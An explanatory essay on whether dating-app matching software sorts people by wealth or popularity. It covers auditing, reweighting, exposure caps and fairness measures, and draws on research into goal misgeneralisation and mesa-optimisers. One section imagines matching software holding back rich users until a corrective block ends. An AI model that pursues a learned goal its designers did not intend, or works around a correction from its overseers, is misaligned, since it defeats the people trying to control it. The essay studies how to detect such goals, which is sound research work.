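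An app can pair people by wealth without looking at any sign of it. Suppose rich people receive more likes, and the software pairs people only by how many likes they have. It will tend to pair rich people with each other, but changing a user's photograph won't affect their introductions until new viewers respond to it.

A model may also use a clue to wealth without pairing people of similar wealth, for example to predict how often they log in. To connect a feature to the pattern, the auditor has to measure how the couples change, as well as whether individual scores change. Testing one clue at a time can also miss the effect, because when many clues overlap, removing any one of them may barely change the model's output.

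### The coin that moved

Training can leave it unclear what a model has learned to pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In training, the researchers always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved it to random places.

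The trained agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal. The designers had specified the reward correctly, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

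The agent wasn't completely indifferent to the coin, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that a similar agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. The 2023 study also tested a different agent, called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which kept learning on the test levels. It learned to go for the coin without any information about rewards on those levels.

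In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, because the target had always been a yellow line.

In one experiment, an agent needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for opening the chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting as many as possible worked well. When keys became plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, although it needed only half. Matching software that learned to collect likes while they were scarce might similarly keep collecting them for users who already have more than they can answer.

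When software is scored on how many conversations it produces, pairing people by wealth is a side effect if it happens because it raises that number. It would be a learned goal if the software kept doing it even where it led to fewer conversations. Such a goal would also differ from the hidden incentives that Krueger and colleagues studied, where changing the environment raised a program's later scores.

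### Separating taste from wealth

A dating version of the coin test needs new data in which taste and wealth are no longer correlated. Suppose an app learned to match people in a city where opera lovers were rich and football fans were poor. Pairing people by taste or by wealth would have produced the same couples. The company then launches the app in a city where opera is free and draws as many poor people as rich ones.

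Julia is rich and loves opera. The app can introduce her to Karl, who is poor and loves opera, or to Leo, who is rich and loves football. The company introduces some pairs at random and finds that pairs like Julia and Karl have a long conversation 20% of the time, and pairs like Julia and Leo 10% of the time. The company then uses the old model, without retraining it, to choose matches for 1,000 people in Julia's position.

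If the model always picks people like Karl, it is matching by taste and will produce about 200 long conversations. If it always picks people like Leo, it is matching by wealth, or something closely tied to wealth, and will produce about 100. If it picks at random, it has probably failed to recognise either trait in the new city, which is a loss of skill and isn't evidence about its goal. The random introductions are essential because choosing people like Leo would serve the target if rich couples really did talk more in the new city.

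Even a model that always chose Leo might be choosing by something other than wealth, such as neighbourhood or style of photograph. Langosco and colleagues had the same problem because their agent could have been heading for the wall rather than going right. They made the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The dating company would have to separate wealth from neighbourhood in the same way.

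Many recommenders only score each pair. Such a model could choose Leo because it learned in the old city to add points for an expensive holiday photograph. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill in models that learn to predict from labelled examples. If a recommender only predicts likes, saying it has a learned goal adds little to saying it relies on a feature that no longer predicts them.

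The difference between a pattern and an objective matters more if the software plans a series of introductions. The company could temporarily stop it from introducing rich people to each other and see what it does. If the model merely adds points for photographs, it would move on to the next names on its list, but if it has the goal of pairing rich users, it might hold them back until the block ended. Holding them back would be much better evidence of a goal than pairing rich users again, because the model would have found another way to get the same result.

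### Searches inside a model

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets a stricter standard. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that.

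Training a neural network is also a search, because the learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to improve its score. The resulting network usually just carries out what it has learned, but training could produce one that performs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. No programmer wrote the objective it uses, the mesa-objective, so it may differ from the one used in training. In their example, an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to search for doors or for red things, and the difference would show only when it met a blue door.

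Dating software often contains an optimiser, such as a program that compares possible pairings and picks the one with the most expected mutual likes. This isn't mesa-optimisation, because engineers wrote both the search and the objective. Mesa-optimisation would require something like a network that learned on its own to compare plans for introducing people over several months and rank them by how similar the couples' incomes would be.

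Under this definition, researchers would have to look inside the network to establish that it has an objective. They would need to find where it represents alternative plans and how it scores them, then change the scoring and check whether its choices change accordingly. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. An agent can run right and jump over whatever is in the way without comparing any plans.

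### Does a goal need an internal representation?

The two papers attribute goals in different ways. Langosco and colleagues compare whether a system's behaviour is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a "device" following a fixed rule. They tried this in a small grid where they could calculate the probabilities. A program that reliably went to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of pursuing a goal, and one that got stuck when they moved its starting point had a probability of about 7%.

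The same reasoning applies to the block on introductions between rich people. Suppose that after it ends, a goal-directed system would create rich couples 90% of the time and a fixed rule 50% of the time. If nine of the next ten couples are rich, that result has a probability of 39% under the goal and 1% under the fixed rule, making it about 40 times as likely under the goal. Someone who thought both explanations equally likely beforehand should now be about 98% sure of the goal, while someone who had given it one chance in a thousand should still give it only about 4%.

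That dependence on prior beliefs is a weakness. Langosco and colleagues admit that useful priors are hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments. One can also always invent a goal that fits a system's behavior. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. Assigning a goal to a system is therefore informative only if the goal predicts something that a simple rule doesn't.

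Looking inside a system can help because its behaviour in familiar situations can fit several goals that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. If the system chooses its actions by searching for whatever scores well on an internal objective, knowing that objective should help to predict what it will do in a new situation. But Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether a system needs such a search to have a coherent objective, or whether a search is enough.

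An internal score can also suggest the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose its moves and another, the critic, that estimated how much reward was coming. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images with and without the coin. The coin made no significant difference to the estimate, but being near the end of the level raised it a lot. The estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent ran through the wall and kept going right. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that it would stop.

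For dating software, behaviour seems the better everyday standard for deciding whether a pattern counts as an objective, as long as the supposed objective correctly predicts the software's choices in situations designed to separate it from other explanations. Evidence of an internal search would justify a stronger claim, and it would matter most for software with enough freedom to find new ways of producing the same kinds of couples. Users can lose out even when the pattern is an ordinary side effect, so it doesn't have to qualify as an objective to deserve correction.

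### Which meanings fit real services?

Some known patterns were design choices. When members stated no ethnic preference, Coffee Meets Bagel deliberately used their own ethnicity as the preference, and it explained this only after a member complained. Tinder also chose to give its users a hidden desirability score. One account claims the app showed people to others with similar scores; if so, it paired them by popularity on purpose.

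Breeze's suspected bias looks more like a side effect. Its algorithm aimed to produce matches and had no data on ethnicity, so any effect on dark-skinned users would have come through likes or other indirect clues. The South Korean app's preference for highly rated people could have been deliberate or a side effect. Çeldir's simulation shows that aiming for revenue or for matches would favour popular people, but the app's real rule isn't public.

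Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, has said that the app has no "attractiveness score", according to Fortune (2024). A spokesperson told the magazine that Hinge combines Gale and Shapley's matching procedure with machine learning based on whom people have liked. That procedure pairs people of equal popularity when everyone prefers the same people, so Hinge could sort people by popularity as a side effect, without calculating a score for it.

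It is uncertain whether apps pair people by wealth at all, so it is too early to say which meaning of "objective" applies. If an app does pair people by income, this seems most likely to be a side effect of shared tastes or similar ways of life, perhaps reinforced by features such as photographs and neighbourhoods. The software could produce this pattern without having a goal of its own.

None of these companies has published a test that could reveal a learned goal or an internal search. Both seem unlikely in software that estimates the chance of a like and passes that estimate to a ranking procedure written by engineers, especially if the company keeps retraining the software. But retraining corrects a mistaken preference only if the new data include pairs that the software tends not to suggest, such as Julia and Karl. An automated matchmaker that decided over several weeks what to ask people,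 whom to suggest and when would have more opportunity to develop a goal.

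## How can an unintended pairing rule be detected and corrected?

A company can check whether its software pairs people by wealth without first deciding whether that pattern counts as an objective. The company needs a record of every introduction the software made and a way to tell which members are rich. Outsiders rarely have either, so a full audit requires the company's cooperation.

### Auditing the introductions

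An auditor begins by choosing a trait and defining exactly what pattern would count as sorting. Software might introduce rich people mostly to each other or show poor people to fewer viewers, and it can do either without the other. Checking one trait at a time can also miss a pattern that depends on several. If the software rarely shows older women on low incomes but often shows older rich women and younger poor ones, checking age or income alone will not reveal much.

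The auditor then compares the recommended pairs with a baseline of eligible pairs, meaning all those the software could have introduced given both people's filters for age, distance and so on. Suppose half the members are rich and half are poor, so that half of the eligible pairs belong to the same class. If 68% of 1,000 recommended pairs do, luck is a very unlikely explanation, since chance alone would almost never produce more than 55%. With only 100 pairs, chance would produce 60% or more about 3% of the time. (A real audit needs larger numbers, because the same person appears in many pairs.)

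This comparison misses any sorting that the eligibility rules cause. If rich and poor people live in different districts and the app only introduces people within three kilometres of each other, most eligible pairs will already be people of the same class. The recommended pairs will look no different from the baseline, even though the distance limit is keeping the classes apart.

Next, the auditor holds stated tastes constant. Suppose 80% of the rich and 20% of the poor like opera, and the software only introduces people who agree about it. The chance that two opera lovers belong to the same class is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and it is the same for two people who dislike opera. Among opera lovers, 68% of both recommended and eligible pairs are therefore from the same class. The excess disappears, which shows that the software is using nothing beyond the stated taste. But 68% of its introductions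 are still within one class, which remains a problem for a company that wants rich and poor to meet.

Some things that an auditor might hold constant are results of the bias. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of activity. People whom an app rarely shows may lose interest and log in less, so comparing only equally active users would hide the harm. Holding many things constant also leaves too few people to compare, since ten yes/no tastes alone divide the members into 1,024 groups.

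In the last step, the auditor copies a profile, changes only the trait or a clue to it, and runs both versions through the ranking. If the order changes, the edit caused it, which the earlier steps can't establish. But a new copy has no likes, so the test misses any effect that works through likes unless the company shows the fake profile to real members. The test can also miss a clue's effect when other clues in the profile convey the same information, and it can't identify what goal the system has learned.

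### Traits the service does not record

An audit for popularity can use the service's own records of likes, but an audit for ethnicity usually can't rely on the service's records, and European law makes the data hard to collect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle bans companies from processing data that reveal ethnic origin, with an exception for people who give explicit consent. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubt that this exception is enough, because nobody can check whether the volunteers resemble everyone else. The audit will exaggerate the gap between ethnic groups if the users whom an app rarely shows are the keenest to take part, and it may find no gap if those users have already left.

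The EU's AI Act lets developers process sensitive personal data under strict conditions to remove bias from "high-risk" systems, but its list of those systems doesn't include dating apps.

Guessing ethnicity from names would probably fall under the same ban, and wrong guesses would make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose dark-skinned users make up 10% of an app's members and appear 80 times a month each, while everyone else appears 100 times. A program guesses each person's group and is right 85% of the time for both groups. Because the minority is small, 61% of the people it labels as dark-skinned are light-skinned. The two labelled groups appear 92.3 and 99.6 times on average, so the measured gap is about 7 when the real gap is 20.

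Some corrections need no data on ethnicity. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that Breeze, the Dutch app whose makers suspected its algorithm of bias, could reduce popularity bias. This would remove only the disadvantage that popularity bias causes. They also describe a proposal to make every recommendation mutual, so that if Ben sees Dana, Dana also sees Ben. A service that gives each active user at least five recommendations a day would then also show each of them to at least five people.

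Other causes are unrelated to the ranking. Breeze used to arrange dates only in bars, which may have put off some Muslims. It now also lets couples choose where to meet.

### Correcting the data for exposure

Likes reveal what people think only of the profiles they have seen. If a service knows how likely its old software was to show each profile to each viewer, it can give more weight to responses from viewers who were unlikely to be shown that profile. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting.

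Suppose an app has 1,000 men who love opera and 1,000 who love football. Dana appeals to 60% of the opera lovers and 20% of the football fans, so 40% of all the men would like her. The old software showed her to 900 football fans, of whom 180 liked her, and to only 100 opera lovers, of whom 60 did. Her record is 240 likes from 1,000 viewers, or 24%. An opera lover had a 10% chance of seeing her, so each one who did counts as 1/0.1 = 10 men. Each football fan who saw her counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1:

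weighted likes: 60 × 10 + 180 × 1.11 = 800

weighted viewers: 100 × 10 + 900 × 1.11 = 2,000

The corrected rate is 800/2,000, or 40%. But if only ten opera lovers had seen Dana, each would count as 100 men, and a single extra like would raise her estimate by five percentage points. If none had seen her, no weighting could recover how many would have liked her. The method therefore depends on some random showings, which result in a few fewer likes.

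Kawamura, Udagawa and Tateno (2025), in *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching*, applied this idea to pairs. They divided by the total weight, as in the example, and capped each weight at 50 so that a few rare showings couldn't dominate. They tested the method on three datasets, none of them from dating: 5,000 simulated users whose true preferences they knew, up to 10,000 computer scientists who had written papers together, and up to 5,000 members of a review site who had declared that they trusted each other. The table compares it with a standard reciprocal recommender that makes no correction:

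| Measure | Simulated users | Co-authors | Review site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy (1 is perfect) | 0.299 → 0.307 | 0.459 → 0.475 | 0.468 → 0.472 |
| Share of users in at least one top-ten list | 50% → 76% | 42% → 45% | 43% → 45% |
| Inequality of exposure (0 is equal, 1 is the maximum) | 0.708 → 0.535 | 0.688 → 0.686 | 0.695 → 0.679 |

Exposure became much more equal only among the simulated users, where the researchers had created the bias with a known rule. Inequality barely changed among the co-authors. The real networks record links between people but not what a recommender displayed, so the researchers estimated the chances of exposure from clues such as a person's number of links. They also treated randomly chosen unlinked pairs as failures, though some of those people might have got on well.

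The method made training only 5% to 10% slower. Poor estimates of exposure are a bigger risk. When the researchers removed important clues from their exposure model, accuracy on the simulated data fell to 0.295, slightly below the uncorrected recommender, although many more users still appeared in the lists. A more elaborate version did better, at 0.302. A dating service that logs every profile it shows would have less trouble estimating exposure, so a test on such logs might give better results than the tests on the two real networks did.

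### Limiting how often one person appears

Even with correct estimates, software can send too many men to Clara. A service can limit this crowding directly. In *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) tested how best to do this on CoupLink, a Japanese dating service.

CoupLink scores each pair by multiplying four probabilities: that the man logs in, that he likes the woman, that she logs in, and that she likes him back. It then recommends the highest-scoring women to each man. The researchers wanted a measure that discounts matches with someone who has too many of them. They assumed that a woman can pursue only one match a day, so the number of effective matches she adds is the chance that she gets at least one. If she expects μ matches, that is:

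1 − e^(−μ)

Suppose Clara can expect three matches a day and Dana none. The service produces 3 matches but only 0.95 effective ones. If it caps Clara at 1.5 matches and shows Dana to the men who would otherwise have seen Clara, they match with Dana half as often as they would with Clara, which gives Dana 0.75. Total matches fall to 2.25, but effective matches rise to 0.78 + 0.53 = 1.31.

In simulations with about 8,000 men and 5,000 women, using CoupLink's own predictions, caps had the same effect:

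| Rule | Matches per man per day | Effective matches per man per day | A man's chance of a match | A woman's chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoupLink's current software | 0.118 | 0.058 | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| At most 140 men see each woman | 0.103 | 0.061 | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| At most 1.5 expected matches per woman | 0.093 | 0.062 | 4.0% | 9.3% |

The last rule produced about a fifth fewer matches than the current software but increased the number of effective matches by 7%. It lowered men's chance of getting any match, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how crowded popular women's inboxes are. Caps also have to be loose. In a smaller simulation, a strict limit on how many men saw each woman reduced matches by 14% without increasing the number of effective ones.

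Sekiya and colleagues then used the last rule for two weeks in January 2026 in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and compared the change there with the change in Kansai and Tokai. Women in Kanto received about 0.26 more likes each from a day's recommendations. The effects on matches were too small to distinguish from chance, and messages fell slightly. The researchers attribute this to the top 0.1% of women's daily records, which attracted many likes but very little conversation. Without those records, effective matches and the chance of a match rose significantly.

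That exclusion calls for some caution, because it removes the women who lost attention and keeps those who gained it. The experiment also had one treated region and one comparison area, so the researchers call their significance tests suggestive.

These outcomes are counts of likes, matches and messages, so they can't show who met whom. The rule could even strengthen sorting by popularity. Sekiya and colleagues prove that it gives the same result as going through all pairs from the highest score to the lowest and accepting each one that fits under the limits. With a limit of one partner each, this procedure again pairs Adam with Clara and leaves Ben with Dana. CoupLink's limits are looser and affect only a few women, so any such effect would probably be much weaker there.

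A service could change its target instead. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) uses Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's expected benefits instead of adding them, so an improvement counts for more if it goes to someone who has little. In the four-person example, pairing equals gives 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.04 × 0.04, and mixing gives 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16. The products are equal, so pairing people of equal popularity scores no higher under this target.

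### Putting a price on competition

Economists have another way to spread attention, which treats popular people as if they were expensive. *Matching Theory-based Recommender Systems in Online Dating* (Tomita, Togashi and Moriwaki, 2022) describes a plan to use it on Tapple, a Japanese app with more than seven million registered users. The method comes from Eugene Choo and Aloysius Siow's 2006 model of marriage, which built on Becker's theory. The software calculates the imaginary payments between partners that would make the number of men who want each woman equal the number she has room for, and vice versa.

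If x's interest in y is p and y's interest in x is q, the model gives the probability that they match as:

e^((p + q)/2) × √(chance that x stays single) × √(chance that y stays single)

Each person's chances, including the chance of staying single, must add up to 1. Someone with many admirers is unlikely to stay single, which lowers the last factor and makes her a less likely match for any one of them. Solving these equations for the four-person service gives the men's interest after the imaginary payments:

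| | Clara | Dana | Clara's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either man, before payments | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Adam, after payments | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Ben, after payments | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Ben would have to transfer 0.49 to match with Clara, and Dana would have to transfer the same amount to Adam. Clara still comes first for both men, so a list with room for one name would recommend her to both. But her lead is now so small that a modest individual preference for Dana could outweigh it. The model also doesn't sort these four people by popularity, because it adds the two people's interest, whereas CoupLink's score multiplies the probabilities. It predicts that 53% of each man's matches would be with Clara.

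The calculation takes a lot of computing because it covers every possible pair. A million men and a million women make a trillion pairs, and Tomita and colleagues were looking for approximations that would avoid calculating them all. They described the planned system but reported no results.

Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2019), in *Prediction and Congestion in Two-Sided Markets*, had earlier tried the same model on data from SweetRing, a Taiwanese service with three times as many men as women. About 35% of the time, their method's list of ten included at least one person the user had liked, while lists from ordinary methods almost never did. Some of that gain may not come from prices, because their method also restricted each user's candidates to a smaller market built from browsing records. The lists were also more diverse, with the number of different people recommended rising from under 30% to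 over 60% of the number of recommendations.

*Reducing Recommendation Inequality via Two-Sided Matching* (Chen, Hsieh and Lin, 2023) describes a field experiment that the same researchers then ran on a dating platform. They randomly divided all of the platform's registered users into one group that received the new recommendations and two control groups with other algorithms, according to NTU Highlights' *Reducing Recommendation Inequality on Online Dating* (2023), a summary from National Taiwan University. The new system recommended a wider range of women and eliminated "superstars", users recommended to very many people. Compared with the control groups, women who received the new recommendations were more likely to like the people on their lists, and men were more likely to get a like in return.

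The group also had the most matches. NTU Highlights reports "more than 1.2 times more" than in the control groups, which could mean a little over 20% more or more than twice as many. Chen and colleagues call the increase substantial.

This is the best evidence that a dating service can spread attention more evenly without losing matches, because it comes from real users and random assignment. But the three groups shared one pool of people. If the new system sends its men to less popular women, the popular women have more time to answer men in the control groups, which improves those groups' results. Other spillovers could favour the new system. The benefit might also change once everyone uses the new system. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) cites a large trial of online job-search advice in which the gains in employment and earnings shrank as more people received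 the advice.

The published results do not show whether the couples became less alike in popularity or income. Removing superstars changes how much attention each person gets, but a service could remove them and still introduce people only to others of their own rank.

### Measures of fairness that conflict

A company that wants to treat two groups fairly must decide what to equalise. The Dutch human rights institute that assessed Breeze objected to the app showing dark-skinned users less often, which suggests that groups should get equal exposure. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain why that may be the wrong standard. If members of one group usually find a partner after a single date and leave, the app will show them less often than people who like to date many partners, but this harms nobody.

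Equal exposure, equal numbers of matches and equal accuracy can each require a different ranking. Suppose groups A and B have equally many members and the app has 1,000 showings to divide between them. For group A, 600 possible showings have a 20% chance of leading to a match. For group B, only 200 do, perhaps because most viewers prefer group A. Every other showing has a 5% chance. The app always uses a group's best showings first, and "accuracy" here means the share of showings that lead to a match:

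| What the app equalises | Showings, A and B | Matches, A and B | Accuracy, A and B | Total matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 500 and 500 | 100 and 55 | 20% and 11% | 155 |
| Matches | 320 and 680 | 64 and 64 | 20% and 9% | 128 |
| Accuracy | 750 and 250 | 127.5 and 42.5 | 17% and 17% | 170 |

Equal accuracy gives the most matches in this example, but group A gets three times as many as group B. Equalizing matches reduces the total by a quarter and means that group B gets far more rejections. An auditor who measured only accuracy would judge the last row fair, but one who counted showings would judge it discriminatory.

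Another standard, equity, gives each group exposure in proportion to its merit, such as its popularity. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think it is a poor fit for dating because it implies that some ethnic groups deserve more attention than others. It would still improve on some algorithms. In the invented example about Breeze, where software chose between a light-skinned and a dark-skinned person, exposure in proportion to likes would give the light-skinned person 58% of the showings instead of 95%.

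### Does correction override what users want?

If most users prefer group A, showing them more of group B gives them fewer people they like and, in the table, fewer matches. Celdir and colleagues also conclude that some bias against unpopular users can raise both a platform's revenue and its users' chances of finding someone. A critic could fairly object that a company shouldn't try to improve its customers' taste in partners.

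A user's freedom to choose is different from a service's choice of whom to show. The Dutch institute relied on this distinction when it said that users may prefer any ethnicity but that Breeze may not amplify their preferences. A man who sees Dana can still reject her, but if the service never shows her to him, it has made that choice for him based on a prediction. That prediction may come from other people's behaviour, as it did for the woman who told Coffee Meets Bagel that she had no ethnic preference.

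In the experiment by Yoo and colleagues, sorting fell when users could see who had liked them, although they were no freer to choose than before. The existing pattern therefore doesn't simply reflect what people want. A service that showed everyone this information might reduce sorting without changing its ranking, but it would lose the revenue from selling that information.

The distinction is much weaker when an app shows only a handful of people a day. If Breeze uses one of five places to correct its ranking, the user loses a fifth of the profiles the software would otherwise have picked, and can't scroll on to find them. Showing someone more often doesn't always help them either, if most of the extra viewers say no.

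It also gives little guidance on preferences that users state openly. Some apps let people filter out an ethnic group. Applying that filter respects the user's choice but helps to exclude people. Breeze offers no such filter, but its users can still reject everyone from a particular group. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the institute's decision doesn't make clear whether an app may reproduce such preferences if it doesn't amplify them.
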